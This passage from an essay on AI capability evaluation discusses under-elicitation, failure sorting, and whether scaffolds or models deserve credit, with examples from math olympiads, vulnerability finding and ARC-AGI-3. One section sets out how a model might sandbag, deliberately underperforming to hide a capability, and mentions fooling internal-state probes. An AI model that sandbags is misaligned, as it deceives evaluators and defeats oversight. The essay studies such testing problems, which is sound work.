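| – from IMO 2024, reworded | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| – newly written | 15.9% | 17.5% |

Converted from percentages into points, the pipeline's gain on the advanced set was fifteen out of a possible 210. Eight of those points came from the USAMO problems, five from the reworded IMO problems, and only two from the eighteen problems newly written by former olympiad medallists. The new problems may have been harder for the model to start, and a checking loop can repair a nearly correct proof but can't supply a missing idea. Or the model may have seen the published problems in training and half remembered the solutions. Either way, someone who tested the model on the new problems without the pipeline would have reached nearly the same conclusion about its ability as someone who used it. A modest result for the pipeline suited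 Luong and colleagues, who were also presenting a competing system, Google's Gemini Deep Think, which scored 61.1% on the same eighteen problems.

The USAMO row is the one that bears on *Proof or Bluff?* The best model in that test earned about a quarter of the marks, and about half once it could check and revise its work. That is still far from mastery, but it is much better than the near-total failure that supported the original conclusion.

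All of these reversals come from one pipeline and one kind of task. Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on software repairs nearly doubled under stronger elicitation, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to proofs, but neither result shows how large it will be for any other model or task.

Under-elicitation also exaggerates progress, because testing an old model badly makes the next one look like a bigger improvement. After the 2025 IMO, Google and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six problems. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl contrasted them with the public models MathArena had tested, none of which had produced a fully correct solution. She took the difference as a sign that models were getting smarter. Huang and Yang got a public model to solve the same five problems. Epoch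 AI interprets the gold medals as mostly realising existing potential. It had written in March that models such as o3-mini seemed to have much of the raw material for the USAMO problems. Riehl's article also reports Terence Tao's remark that what AI can do depends on the testing methodology.

Better elicitation doesn't explain all the progress since then. By May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* had reported a score of 98% for GPT-5.5 on that year's USAMO. GPT-5.5 is a new model with new weights, so its score is no evidence that the models of early 2025 could have done the same with better elicitation.

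### Sorting failures before counting them

The guidelines published by METR (2024) are meant to raise *d* to a respectable level without unlimited work. The score should reflect what a moderate amount of further effort could bring out, even though the testers don't do all of that work themselves. Testers start with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and run it in the best scaffold available, which must at least allow step-by-step reasoning, command-line use, and some way of managing tasks too long for the model's input. Then they examine and sort the model's failures on a set of practice tasks.

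A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small fix removes it on practically every task. METR's examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget unused. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR places tradeoffs between the two, where a fix would help on one task but hurt on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks.

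Testers keep making repairs until they have removed every spurious failure on the practice tasks and dealt with all the major causes of the other failures. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five biggest causes. They then run the real test. Real failures count there, but testers still correct spurious ones by rerunning the task, patching the mistake and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and a third party can read the transcripts to check that they sorted the failures honestly.

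MathArena's experience shows that spurious failures are common. Balunović and colleagues check for suspiciously short answers, which may mean that the company hosting the model capped its output, and for correct answers that the grading software missed. On the IMO problems, Grok 4 often gave only a final answer with no proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* calls such errors "underelicitation" and says that the project has run into several. MathArena's maintainers now try to reproduce a provider's own results before publishing theirs, and they wait until they have explained any discrepancy. Providers have a strong incentive to make their models look good, so a score well below the provider's figure is a reason to suspect the test.

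METR's word "real" can mislead, though, because the guidelines also count a failure as real when the scaffolding isn't sophisticated enough and better tools would take a lot of labour to find or build. One of Gemini's failures at the IMO, submitting an unchecked proof, is on METR's list of spurious failures. Another, a logical error in the middle of a proof, looks like a real failure, and a careful tester might have accepted it as one. Huang and Yang's loop repaired both with the same few prompts.

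METR says that its three categories are based on experience and that it hasn't confirmed them by experiment. It also acknowledges that the procedure can underestimate a capability if a fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure, or overestimate it if testers dismiss a real failure as spurious.

### What the test is meant to rule out

Whether testers have tried hard enough to elicit a capability depends on what they want to rule out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes that evaluators often confuse.

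One aim of elicitation is to put an upper limit on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, building scaffolds for it or fine-tuning it. Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. A team of testers stands in for the people of concern, and the result is an upper limit if the team is at least as capable as they are. One example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model. The premise that testing would detect the capability then depends on a comparison of labour and skill, which outsiders can assess. This approach fails when a developer publishes the weights, since no team can stand in for every AI researcher over the years to come. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as scaffolding methods improve.

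The other purpose is to estimate an upper limit on what the model might do when inputs in real use trigger behaviour that the test inputs didn't. Redwood Research calls this generalization-bounding elicitation. Such behaviour can appear without anyone trying to bring it out, so comparing the skill of testers and attackers doesn't help. Instead, testers construct a version of the model that behaves as badly as they think plausible, for example by fine-tuning it on the dangerous task, and measure how well that version performs.

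Training a model to elicit a capability can fail for ordinary reasons. If testers train the model on human demonstrations, they may teach it a worse method than the one it would have used. Agents in one set of research tasks consulted the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that learned to imitate the experts might do worse. If people grade the model's work, they must be able to tell its best work from its second best, which gets harder as the model improves.

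If the concern behind the criterion about a month of research is that companies will use AI to speed up research, the relevant test is whether skilled engineers can get the project done with the model, and they will have months to try. If the concern is that a model will do unsupervised research inside a company without being asked, those engineers' failure is less reassuring, because the model may not have cooperated with them.

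A model may hide a capability by deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call sandbagging. Repeating the same test doesn't solve this, because every repetition fails for the same reason. Redwood Research describes a dilemma for such a model. If it underperforms on a few tasks, those results will stand out against its other scores and the trend from earlier models, but if it underperforms on many, the developer's ordinary training is likely to remove the habit. The dilemma is weaker for abilities whose level nobody can predict, such as fooling the probes that researchers use to read a model's internal states. Redwood Research judged the models of the time not yet capable of selective sandbagging, but much stronger models have appeared since, and testers have to make that judgement again for each one. To check their own methods, METR suggests that testers try the evaluation on a "password-locked"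 model, which has been trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. If a team's elicitation recovers the hidden skill from nine such models in ten, the team has some evidence that its probability of detecting a capability that is present, *d*, is near 90%. However, a lock that researchers built may be easier to open than a strategy the model developed itself.

### "You did not try hard enough"

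A sceptic about AI may object that if weak elicitation can always explain a failure, nobody could ever show that a model lacks a capability. Whatever the testers tried, an opponent can reply that a better prompt would have worked, and no experiment can refute this. Failed tests would then never count as evidence against a capability, and anyone who wanted to be alarmed could assume that a model already secretly met any criterion.

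The complaint is fair against anyone who says "you did not try hard enough" without giving a reason. In terms of Bayes' rule, they are claiming that *d* was low, and they should support that claim, for example with a method nobody has tried or a failure in the transcripts that looks easy to fix. Huang and Yang could point out that the model kept running out of room for its reasoning. Without such a reason, the objection applies equally to every test, so it can't be used to distinguish bad tests from good ones.

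Testers can limit their claim to saying that the model fails when people with given skills, time, computing power and access try to make it succeed, and that further effort had stopped improving the result. Under METR's evaluation protocol, elicitation is adequate if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance. Another team could refute this claim by working with the model, and METR recommends giving one the chance where possible. It also recommends checking later whether the model's performance outgrew the forecast. Whoever writes a criterion can specify the required effort in advance as an elicitation budget.

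Flat returns from extra attempts don't rule out a capability. Suppose that a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the testers have a perfect checker. Their chance of having seen a success is 0.03% after 300 attempts and 0.06% after 600, so their results look flat. Yet a million attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. This makes no practical difference to anyone who can make only a few hundred attempts, so it matters that a claim about the capability specifies the level of effort. It might matter a great deal to a developer that runs millions of copies of the model.

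Returns from one method can flatten while another method is still untried. If MathArena had drawn 64 proofs for each problem instead of 32, the scores might hardly have changed, and a tester could have reported that more effort no longer helped, missing the gain from the checking loop. A plateau is weak evidence of a capability limit unless testers have varied the kind of effort as well as the amount.

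Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO provides an example of a well-supported inability claim. All six models in MathArena's test scored zero on it. Huang and Yang's pipeline failed with each of its three underlying models. The unreleased models from Google and OpenAI also failed, though they had solved the other five problems. These teams used different methods and badly wanted to succeed. Epoch AI describes the problem as needing abstraction and creativity over a long argument, and cites a difficulty rating by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, that puts it among the three hardest at the IMO since 2000. The claim that AI systems of July 2025 couldn't solve Problem 6, with the effort their makers were willing to spend, is about as safe as such claims get, provided the date is included.

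Often the testers will not get that far before a decision is due. METR's protocol covers the case where a developer's safety case requires 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold. If the range of uncertainty still includes the threshold after one round of tests, the developer must either run more rounds, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. In the second case, a lack of evidence counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests.

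When METR tested OpenAI's o1, a small amount of work on the scaffold raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended. It therefore declined to put a confident upper limit on what the model could do.

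## When success is credited to the scaffold

Once a system has succeeded, nobody can say that the testers didn't try hard enough. Someone who still doubts the capability has to say that the software around the model produced the result:

1. The system, a model inside a scaffold, did the task.
2. The same model failed the task without the scaffold.
3. Whatever makes the difference between failure and success deserves the credit.
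4. So the scaffold deserves the credit, and the model lacks the capability.

If a bare model fails the month-long research project and a system built around it succeeds, the first two premises are established. The third is plausible, but it has a problem if a weaker model fails in the same scaffold. Swapping the model then also makes the difference between failure and success, so by the third premise the model and the scaffold would each deserve all the credit.

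The last step also confuses credit with ability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a scaffold can be one of the conditions under which a model shows what it can do.

People often single out one cause among several. An investigator blames a fire on a cigarette and doesn't mention the oxygen, because every room has oxygen. When a model succeeds in a harness, an engineer who has put a dozen other models through the same harness will credit the model, since that is what changed in the engineer's experience. Someone who has watched the model fail for months in a chat window will credit the harness for the same reason.

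The same reasoning appears in research papers. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 400 grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The model solved 15.5% when it answered in one go and 30% with structured step-by-step reasoning. A pipeline in which some calls looked for patterns and others wrote a program to apply them solved 57.5%, and a version that could explore again after a failure solved 67.25%. A second model, Qwen3-235B, improved in the same way when tested on 99 of the puzzles. Moghe and Chin take this as evidence that the harness, and not the specific model, drives the gain. The results show that the harness works for more than one model, but a much weaker model would have had to improve just as much to show that the choice of model hardly matters.

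### Dividing ninety points

Suppose testers run two models on a large set of research tasks, each model both bare and in the same scaffold. These success rates are invented:

| | Bare | In the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model** | 0% | 5% |
| **Strong model** | 10% | 90% |

Someone who credits the scaffold is looking only at the bottom row, and someone who credits the model is looking only at the right-hand column. Going from the weak bare model to the strong scaffolded one adds 90 points. If the testers upgrade the model first, the upgrade adds 10 points and the scaffold then adds 80. If they add the scaffold first, it adds 5 points and the upgrade then adds 85. Averaging over both orders credits the model with (10 + 85)/2 = 47.5 points and the scaffold with (80 + 5)/2 = 42.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint payoff among players.

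The stronger model alone adds 10 points and the scaffold alone adds 5, so the other 75 appear only when the two are used together. Averaging splits those 75 points equally between them, but that is a convention about fairness, and the test results don't support it over any other split.

In another invented case, the weak model scores 0% bare and 42.5% in the scaffold, and the strong model scores 47.5% bare and 90% in the scaffold. The credits are the same as in the original case. But a thief who stole the strong model's weights without the scaffold would now succeed almost half the time. In the original case he would succeed one time in ten, at least until he wrote his own scaffold.

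The shares also depend on which weak model the testers chose. If they had used last year's model instead, and it had scored 5% bare and 80% in the scaffold, the strong model's credit would fall to 7.5 points and the scaffold's would rise to 77.5, even though the strong model had not changed. The four success rates are therefore worth publishing, but the shares are of little use to an alarmed reader.

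### When the scaffold did do it

The sceptic's reply is sometimes correct. The clearest case is a scaffold that contains the answer, like the prompt that tells a model to output 57 and then asks for 23 + 34. Swapping in a much weaker model detects this, because the score will hardly change. A drop in the score is harder to interpret, since the weaker model may have failed for a trivial reason. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano, that could spot a decades-old flaw in an operating system but couldn't reliably produce valid JSON, a standard data format. Fort had to write a lot of code just to read its answers. In a scaffold less tolerant of formatting errors, the model might have appeared unable to find anything.

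A task-specific scaffold may instead contain a strategy for the tasks in the test. The best check is to run the system on tasks that the scaffold's builder has never seen. Testers can also remove parts of the scaffold and see how far the score falls. Moghe and Chin's pipeline lost 5.75 points without a scratchpad that the model used while writing programs, but only 0.75 without feedback from failed attempts. Removing parts one at a time can mislead, though, because if two prompts contain the same hint, removing either one leaves the score unchanged.

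If the scaffold passes the hard step to another program, testers can remove that program or rig it, as with the calculator that returns a wrong product. They then have to decide whether the criterion was about the step that program performs. A research system that fails without a statistics package has probably lost a tool that human researchers also rely on.

A scaffold that uses brute-force search, generating thousands of candidates and checking each one, may succeed with a model that is almost always wrong, so testers should give plain repeated attempts the same budget for comparison. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* for a method in which a model keeps revising its scaffold based on its results. They averaged scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 over three models. With five attempts per task and tests to pick out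 the successes, the original scaffold solved 82.0% of tasks and the revised ones 79.0%. On a single attempt, the best revised scaffold solved 69.7% and the original 67.6%. Most of the apparent improvement came from trying five times. However, revision beat repeated attempts in long games that the models had to learn as they played.

Finally, a person may be making decisions while the system runs. Testers can count these interventions, but they should also record what the person told the system each time, because a single hint about where to look can help more than a hundred restarts.

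### Small models and the bugs that Mythos found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release generally. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found serious flaws in widely used software and often wrote working attacks on them. Two of the paper's examples led to a dispute about credit. One was a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an outsider take complete control of a machine. The other was a subtler flaw, in OpenBSD for 27 years, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

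In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". He founded AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding security flaws. Fort isolated the faulty FreeBSD function, gave it to eight small or cheap models with some context, and asked for a security assessment. All eight found the flaw. In the OpenBSD test, only one of the eight recovered the full chain, even though the prompt told the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is central to the bug.

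Fort says these results are an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided search, because the models were given the right function. He replies that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way. But if a person who already knows the answer picks the function, that person has done the narrowing that the scaffold was supposed to do.

A reader then suggested a better test, which was to show the models the FreeBSD function after its maintainers had fixed it. This resembles the half of Harding and Sharadin's test for trying that requires the output to change when something relevant to the task changes. Fort ran the reader's test three times on each of several models and published the results. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, correctly called the repaired code safe every time. Three other models that had found the original flaw in every run also reported a flaw in the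 repaired code every time. For those three, "all eight found it" means very little, since a program that answers "vulnerable" to everything would have done as well.

Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, published a critical reply, *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times on each task. Given the whole FreeBSD file, the models named the right function as the main problem and explained part of the mechanism in only two of forty runs. Given the whole OpenBSD file, they never produced a completely correct answer. Semgrep concludes that models don't find these bugs without extremely revealing hints.

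Its own results support Fort more than that. When Semgrep supplied just the FreeBSD function, the three leading commercial models flagged it in all 24 runs. OpenBSD was much harder, and of those three models only Opus 4.6 gave the full explanation, in one run of eight. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, says that the models "still mostly failed" when given the function, which is a fair description of the OpenBSD runs but not of the FreeBSD runs.

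Fort's follow-up removed the hand-picked function. His scanner sends every file through the same three stages. A cheap model writes a security briefing, a second call looks for flaws, and several rounds of sceptical review filter the findings. He first ran six models three times each on the complete FreeBSD file, both before and after the repair. Five of the six found the flaw at least twice, and those five never reported it in the repaired file. This answers much of the objection about false alarms, at least for this bug. But even in AISLE's own scaffold, swapping the model changes the result. On a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs and gpt-5.4-nano in one. Fort chose that flaw because the scanner did best on it, and says the scanner would probably miss most of the fifteen OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found with its full system.

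He then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code. Hundreds of findings survived the filter, and he reviewed the top 30 or 40 with coding assistants. Some were real bugs that nobody had reported. The weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known bugs, cost less than $100 in API fees. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reran the scanner on about fifty files with two open models. Both at first seemed to miss the known flaw.

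Mythos had a scaffold too, though a simple one. Carlini and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, gave it a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, assigned each copy a different file, and had another copy check the reports. A separate program, AddressSanitizer, confirmed memory errors by detecting them as the code ran. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Some of the success therefore came from repeated runs and an exact checker, which can also be used with other models.

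The swap that matters most for Anthropic's claim concerns attacks. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the target lacked some of the browser's usual defences. The penetration tester's essay reports results from ExploitBench, which tests the same skill on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos reached the most severe level on 16 to 18 of 41 bugs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one or two. Fort asked small models how they would build an exploit but never tested whether they could, and he allows that exploit building may depend more on the best models.

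The two camps were therefore mostly right about different tasks. Cheap models do well at recognising a simple flaw in code that somebody has already narrowed down, and the system around them matters a great deal. For building attacks, the evidence suggests that the model matters more than the system. Commentators often cited Fort's first study as though it covered both tasks. An alarm criterion that mentions only "finding and exploiting vulnerabilities" would invite the same confusion.

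How much people contributed is less clear. Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, counts three FreeBSD advisories each for AISLE and Anthropic in April 2026. He names two people as the discoverers, Joshua Rogers, who used AISLE's system, and Nicholas Carlini, who used Claude. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos found almost all of its flaws without human intervention after the initial prompt. The advisory counts can't confirm that either system worked with so little help, because they don't record what the people did.

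Another gap is that nobody outside Anthropic knows how often Mythos wrongly flags sound code, as Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out. The point is a good one even if Bruce Schneier advises AISLE, as the penetration tester's essay says he does.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, present a case in which the scaffold contributes far more. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks it takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves. In earlier tests, language models solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues solved it with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using gpt-4.1-mini,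 a small and cheap model.

Their system, MAKER, makes a separate set of model calls for every move. Each call receives the position of the disks, the previous move and the strategy, and returns the next move and the new position. The scaffold discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because the model has usually become confused when it produces them. It keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance of completing all *s* moves is

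[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*]^(−*s*)

Suppose the model makes one mistake in a thousand moves. Without voting, its chance of finishing a million moves is effectively zero. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, as in MAKER, the chance is about 99.9%. A weaker model that makes one mistake in a hundred would finish only about a third of the time with a required lead of three, but about 99% of the time with a lead of four. If the model is wrong more often than it is right, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

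Unusually, swapping in a worse model makes the run more expensive over a wide range of accuracy without making it fail. Below 50% accuracy, though, the run fails no matter how many votes are taken. Meyerson and colleagues found that small models were about as accurate per move as more advanced reasoning models. The scaffold greatly extended what the models could do with an ordinary ability to follow a rule.

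But the prompt also contained the strategy. With an even number of disks, the smallest disk moves every other turn, always in the same direction, and each move in between is forced. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows this can write a short program that solves the puzzle. They supplied the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from coming up with one. They add that models asked for a strategy most often suggest this one, and that earlier models failed at long tasks even when the prompt contained a correct plan. The success therefore came from the division into single moves and the voting, not from the strategy alone.

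However, MAKER's result is weak evidence that a model meets the criterion about a month of research. It shows that an unreliable model can carry out a very long procedure if somebody has already broken it into steps the model usually gets right. Meyerson and colleagues took the steps as given and left finding them automatically as an open problem, but working out the steps is a large part of research.

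### Help with Pokémon

In 2025 the same quarrel reached a much larger audience through Twitch streams of language models playing Pokémon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red and got stuck for long stretches. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, using a scaffold built by Joel Z, a developer unaffiliated with Google. Viewers objected that Gemini had more help. Its scaffold read the game's memory to give the model a text map, and included specialised helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Joel Z warned against treating the streams as a benchmark.

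He was right to, because the streams differ in both model and scaffold. Comparing them fills only two opposite cells of the two-by-two table.

The kinds of help also differ. A text map mostly makes up for the model's poor vision. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the boulder helper as another copy of the same model with its own prompt, though it looks like a separate program doing the hard step. Joel Z also changed the scaffold during the first run and once told the model that it had to speak to a certain character twice, so a human decision contributed to that run. He left the scaffold unchanged in a second run, and Gemini finished in about 400 hours instead of about 800. The second run answers the objection about interventions, but not the objection that he had built the scaffold for that particular game. To answer that, he would have had to run it on games he hadn't prepared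 for.

### Marcus and the case for hybrid AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the commentators who cited Fort's study, has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, as a calculator or a Python interpreter does. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he claims that the success of models with such tools supports this hybrid approach and counts against the idea that larger language models are enough.

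The case for this is strong, because much of what people admire in these systems comes from symbolic parts checking what the network proposes. Marcus predicted that networks alone would be unreliable at exact, rule-governed work, and AI companies now routinely give their models code interpreters. MAKER needed at least three model calls for every move of a puzzle that a short program solves perfectly, which shows how much computation exactness takes when it has to come from a network. In Moghe and Chin's pipeline, the model wrote programs, and an ordinary interpreter ran them on each puzzle's examples to see which ones worked. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, repeated attempts averaged 72.3% when the model chose its own best answer and 82.0% when exact tests were used to choose it.

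The main difficulty is deciding how much symbolic machinery makes a system a hybrid. Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline had only prompts and a loop, yet Gemini reached a reported gold-medal score with it. If a loop is enough to make a system hybrid, then so is nearly every program that runs a language model, and the claim loses most of its content. Interpreters also existed for decades without anyone getting them to solve such problems from a description in English. Replacing the model with one from 2019 would ruin the result, even though the symbolic parts would be unchanged.

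Marcus could accept all of this, since he wants both parts. But then his argument is about how to build AI and can't be used to dismiss what a system has done. If hybrids are the right design, a language model with an interpreter is a better example of AI than the model alone, so its success more clearly meets a criterion about "an AI". Someone who claims only that language models by themselves will never do a month of research should specify bare models in the criterion.

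### When the model writes its own scaffold

The objection that human engineers deserve the credit is much weaker if the model wrote the scaffold, because any strategy in the prompts then came from the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports a controlled test of this, run in August and September 2026. The study used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on how many levels a system completes and how efficiently it does so compared with people.

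Lehmann and Vahdati tested seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each of these nine conditions three times. In each of the 27 runs, the model worked in a fixed, general-purpose coding tool and wrote a complete scaffold for playing the games. The same model then played five development games through that scaffold, received its own code, records, scores and costs, and revised the scaffold. The model went through this cycle twice, with no human edits or advice. The researchers tested all three versions of the scaffold on twenty other games not used in the revisions.

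The first scaffolds averaged 26.1 on the development games and 24.5 on the held-out games, so the two sets were about equally hard to begin with. After two revisions, the average had risen by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out games. Testing only on the development games would therefore have made the improvement look three times as large as it was on new games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, which is compatible with no average benefit. Fifteen runs improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse.

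One reason may be that the models never kept a working scaffold unchanged, although they could have. Each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Choosing whichever version did best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs a fresh test.

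The small average gain measures how much revision helped, and is much weaker evidence about whether models can build a good scaffold in the first place. The first versions scored from 0 to 97, and the final scaffolds that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6. A human engineer's knowledge of the games can't explain those results, although the games are public and some models may have seen them in training. People wrote the coding tool and the instructions, which contained no strategy for any game.

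For other models, human engineering still made a large difference. Anthropic's Opus 5, at its higher effort setting, averaged 39.95 with the scaffolds it had written and revised. The same model scored 100 in Tycho, a scaffold that Lehmann and Vahdati had developed with a colleague. The comparison isn't clean, because Tycho's developers used all the public games when choosing its final design, and Tycho calls the model far more often. Opus 5's own scaffolds relied mainly on code it had written beforehand and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game. Marcus could cite this as a case where ordinary code did most of the playing, although the language model wrote that code.

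Lehmann and Vahdati also had models play through scaffolds that other models had built. Scaffolds by GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, didn't improve the scores of the weaker GPT-5.6 models Terra and Luna, so those two were limited by their own play. Scaffolds by Claude Sonnet 5 scored close to zero even when Sol played through them, so Sonnet's low scores were due at least partly to the scaffolds it built. Lehmann and Vahdati didn't have Sol play through a scaffold by Terra or Luna, so we don't know whether those two can build a good scaffold that they are too weak to use.

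## ARC-AGI-3: one model, several harnesses, different scores

The unfamiliar games that Lehmann and Vahdati used come from ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit, usually called ARC Prize, to build tests of general intelligence. The debate over ARC-AGI-3 scores has since become the most fully documented public dispute about whether a score is due to the model or its harness.

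The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based games that its designers tried to make unlike any existing game. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and reserves the other 55 for a competition.

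ARC Prize scores efficiency level by level. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the level's score is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap slightly above human efficiency. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

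ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The best AI score at launch was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### The launch policy and its reasons

ARC Prize announced that its official leaderboard would not use a harness. Every model would get the same short prompt and no tools, through its provider's general-purpose API. ARC Prize wanted to test models the way it tests people, who come to its testing centre having never heard of the games. If a harness were full of strategies for these games, the score would measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

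To show how much a harness can raise scores on the public games, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize therefore does not put any public-set scores on the official leaderboard.

ARC Prize's other evidence came from researchers it had hired to build general harnesses around three of the public games. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model run Python code to search its record of past moves. ARC Prize then tried this harness on the other public games. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% in both cases.

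ARC Prize concluded that models can read the grids well enough, since Opus 4.6 got a near-perfect score on TR87 through the same interface. It also concluded that success with an engineered harness doesn't carry over from games its builders have seen to games they haven't. The TR87 and BP35 results are poor evidence for the second conclusion. Neither game is among the three that ARC Prize lists as the builders' targets, so going by that list, the Duke harness worked on one new game and failed on another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the 97.1% as coming from a known environment, which also conflicts with the list.

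ARC Prize also predicted that the best scaffolding ideas, if general enough, would move behind the providers' interfaces and eventually into the models themselves. It cited chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as a precedent. By ARC Prize's account, this began as an outside harness around GPT-3, became an internal project at OpenAI, and reached customers as the o1 model. If the prediction is right, banning harnesses can't keep scaffolding out of the test for long.

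### Why the official settings hurt GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find out why GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but then drifted away from it without making a plan. ARC Prize described this as the model's failure to compress its observations and treated it as a trait of the model.

That analysis prompted OpenAI to look at how its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was playing. Sol's official score was 7.8%, although the same model had finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, traces much of the trouble to the official harness:

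1. The model looks at the grid, reasons privately, and replies with a move and perhaps a short note.
2. The harness saves the grid and the visible reply, and throws the private reasoning away.
3. On the next turn, the model can see what it did but not the plan behind it, so it has to interpret the game afresh.
4. When the saved record passes 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there is room for only about 42 grids.
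5. The model then loses its early moves as well, including what happened in the levels that introduced the rules. It also plays much of the game with a nearly full input, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

A model that has lost a rule can often rediscover it by experiment, but each experiment uses actions, and the scoring formula squares the penalty for extra actions.

OpenAI changed two settings, both of which it uses in its own products. It kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and it summarized old turns instead of deleting them, a method it calls compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

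The 7.8% doesn't belong in that comparison because it comes from the semi-private games. The 38.3% also can't be compared directly with the 30.2% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which comes from the semi-private games too, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the two side by side. It's also unclear which set is harder, since the launch paper calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones.

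OpenAI benefits from a finding that its model is better than its official score, but its explanation is specific, and any developer can check it by turning on the same settings. Chollet accepted much of it. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as the settings and the cost were reported, even though this could create "a potential parity issue" between providers.

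The finding also weakens ARC Prize's diagnosis that GPT-5.5 can't commit to a theory, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily give the same impression. But OpenAI reran Sol and not GPT-5.5, so nobody has shown that the diagnosis was wrong.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

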